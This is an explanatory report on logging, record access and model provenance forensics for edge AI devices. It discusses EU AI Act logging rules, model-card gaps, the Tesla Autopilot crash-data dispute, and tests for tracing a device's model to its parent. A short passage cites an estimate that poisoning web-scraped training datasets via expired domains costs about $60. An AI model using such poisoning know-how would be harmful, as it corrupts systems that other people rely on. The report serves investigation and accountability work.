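The heart monitor's entry could still change, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those for logs. No general federal law in the US requires AI devices to keep logs.

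A log could meet the legal requirements and still leave the warehouse case unsolved. The maker could record only the time, the score and the signal to the gate, and keep these records for six months. The technical documents should list the change from build 1.3 to 1.4, but without the frame, the engineer could not confirm the cause by replaying it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss failures in how people and AI divide their work, such as unclear roles or ineffective supervision. For example, a log that contained only the car's detections would have left out the Waymo agent's wrong answer about the school bus.

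ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, is meant to supply some of the missing detail. The standard, still a draft in 2025, describes common logging functions and a shared structure for recorded events. Even once it is finished, makers who follow it would be presumed to comply with the AI Act only after the EU lists a European version in its Official Journal. Because the standard is general, each maker must still decide which values matter for its own product.

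### How complete are the records in practice?

Voluntary documentation leaves out much of what an investigator needs. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that only 44% of nearly 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a model card, although these models accounted for about 90% of downloads. About three quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about one in six described limitations or evaluation.

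A developer who picks a popular model will therefore probably find a model card, but no account of where the model fails. Liang and colleagues measured whether sections were present, which doesn't show that their contents were correct or sufficient. For example, a training section may be a single line naming a dataset.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates large developers on what they disclose about their main models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes in the criteria and in which companies were scored. These models are too large to run on a microcontroller, but developers may use them to label data or train smaller ones.

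Operators also struggle to document what they do. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the gaps at small companies. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the operator's control. If the camera sends its log to the maker's server, the warehouse may have nothing to keep, so it should secure access to the log in the purchase contract.

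Tzoumas (2026), in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, argues that edge devices make these gaps worse. The paper's publisher, Latent AI, sells software for preparing edge models and benefits if buyers worry about the problem. But the paper is right that optimising and quantizing a model after a review produces a different model from the one the reviewer examined. Rabbi and colleagues' experiments independently support this point, because their quantized models gave the same answers for different reasons.

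Some of the paper's other claims go beyond its evidence. It quotes a warning by three US agencies about the "opacity" of training datasets gathered from the web and extends it to modern AI data in general. It also reports that poisoning such a dataset can cost as little as tens of dollars. This is consistent with a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that $60 would have been enough to alter 0.01% of two huge image collections by buying expired web addresses that the collections still pointed to. A person detector whose maker stored 41,200 photographs and their hashes is much less exposed to this attack.

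Tzoumas's two examples of poorly documented models, Microsoft's Florence-2-large and Google's OWLv2, need the memory of a vehicle computer, or at least a single-board computer, so they don't represent the models that run on the smallest devices well.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had recorded.

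Tesla said it did not have the key data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the car's computer. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had the data on its servers. Evidence at the trial showed that the car had sent Tesla a recording of the crash within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla denied hiding anything and blamed mistakes in its handling of the data.

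On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury had to decide whether the system's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers, so its verdict is not a finding that Tesla hid evidence. Tesla said it would appeal.

The hacker could recover the recording because deleting a file usually only marks its space as free, and the contents remain until the computer erases or overwrites them. The same method might work on a single-board computer with a memory card. It rarely works on a microcontroller with a circular log, which has to erase each block of flash before reusing it. In the Tesla case, a server also held a copy, but the camera may hold the only copy of the warehouse frame.

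An investigator should ask for a copy of the device's whole memory, including space marked as free, and for the server's record of what it received. If that record lists an upload at 06:41 and the maker can't produce the file, the investigator at least has proof that the file existed.

### Who may see the records?

Makers have some legitimate reasons to withhold records. Competitors could copy model weights and training data, which can be expensive to produce, and camera frames may show other people. But the score from one forward pass reveals little about a product's design, so a maker needs a better reason to withhold it from someone the device injured.

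European law gives several groups partial access:

- The operator can use the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, to ask for data that a connected product generates. It covers raw and lightly processed data but generally not the results of complex analysis, so it may yield the frame but not the score. The maker can demand confidentiality and, if disclosure would very probably cause serious economic damage, refuse.
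- The worker can request her personal data under data protection law. This may include frames that show her, with other people obscured.
- Authorities can obtain the technical documents and datasets for a high-risk system. They can see source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient.

The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it riskier for makers to withhold records. Once an injured person has made a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The same presumption can apply if a product lacks logging that the law required. A missing log that no law required doesn't trigger this presumption, but a court can still ease the burden of proof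 when technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove.

US federal courts are more cautious about drawing conclusions from lost data. If a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence for a lawsuit, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the data were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Judges would seldom find that intent if a camera overwrote its log because nobody thought to stop it.

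Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the owner or lessee. The official definition of these data excludes audio and video, so the act doesn't settle who controls camera recordings on a driving computer.

A court can often protect secrets without hiding the cause of a failure. It could appoint an independent expert to replay the frame on the maker's computers, see the scores and compare the two builds, without taking a copy of the weights. The expert needs to choose the inputs and check the build's hash, because the maker could otherwise present a version it has already repaired.

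### Working out where a model came from

If the maker has gone out of business or kept no provenance record, an investigator can still learn something from the device. Models in the LiteRT format have the characters "TFL3" near the start of the file, so searching the firmware for them may show where the model begins. The investigator can then extract the model, compute its hash and compare that with the hashes of known releases.

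If two files have the same 32-byte hash, they are almost certainly identical, because two different files have about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of sharing one. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, and the difference could be as small as an edited text label.

The investigator next compares the weights by taking a public model, merging its normalisation layers, quantizing it in the same way and counting how many integers match those on the device. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 integer steps, about 1% of the integers would match by chance, or 3,000 out of 300,000. If 95% match, the device's model almost certainly comes from the public one. Further training lowers the share of matches, so a low result doesn't rule out a common origin.

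Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed a more formal test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network doesn't affect its answers, provided their connections move with them. If two models were trained independently, there is therefore no reason to expect unit 12 in one to resemble unit 12 in the other. The test shuffles the units of one model many times and checks whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the models were trained independently, the original order would match better than all of 99 shuffled orders only 1% of the time.

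If the chip blocks access to the firmware, an investigator can only compare the model's answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, tests whether a suspect model's answers match those of a possible parent model more often than unrelated models' answers do. On more than 600 language models, 90 to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of those that existed.

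The same idea should work for a camera. Suppose unrelated person detectors agree with the public model on at most 64% of 1,000 difficult pictures, while the suspect model agrees on 93%. Chance variation in the 64% has a standard deviation of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 29-point gap is about 19 standard deviations. Quantization alone should not hide a relationship between the two models, since even Rane's 8-bit ResNet-50 changed only about 4% of the original's answers. But models trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes, so the unrelated detectors should include some trained on COCO.

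Published error rates can be misleading when an investigator checks many candidate models. Suppose a test finds 85% of related pairs, and 92% of the links it reports are correct when half of the tested pairs are related. It then wrongly links about 7% of unrelated pairs. If an investigator compares a device's model with 50 public models and only one is the parent, the test will produce three or four false links on average and may miss the parent. These tests have also mostly been evaluated on language models much larger than anything on a microcontroller, so their error rates for small quantized image models could differ.

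Knowing the parent model can help explain a failure, for example if other users have reported that the public model misses people in dark clothes. It can't reveal which photographs the maker added or who approved the build. It also wouldn't help with the warehouse camera, whose model was sound. For that camera, an investigator could imitate the all-black reference test by covering the lens and using a debugging cable to read the numbers entering the model. This would reveal the wrong pixel range without the maker's help, but not when the fault began or how many other cameras have it.
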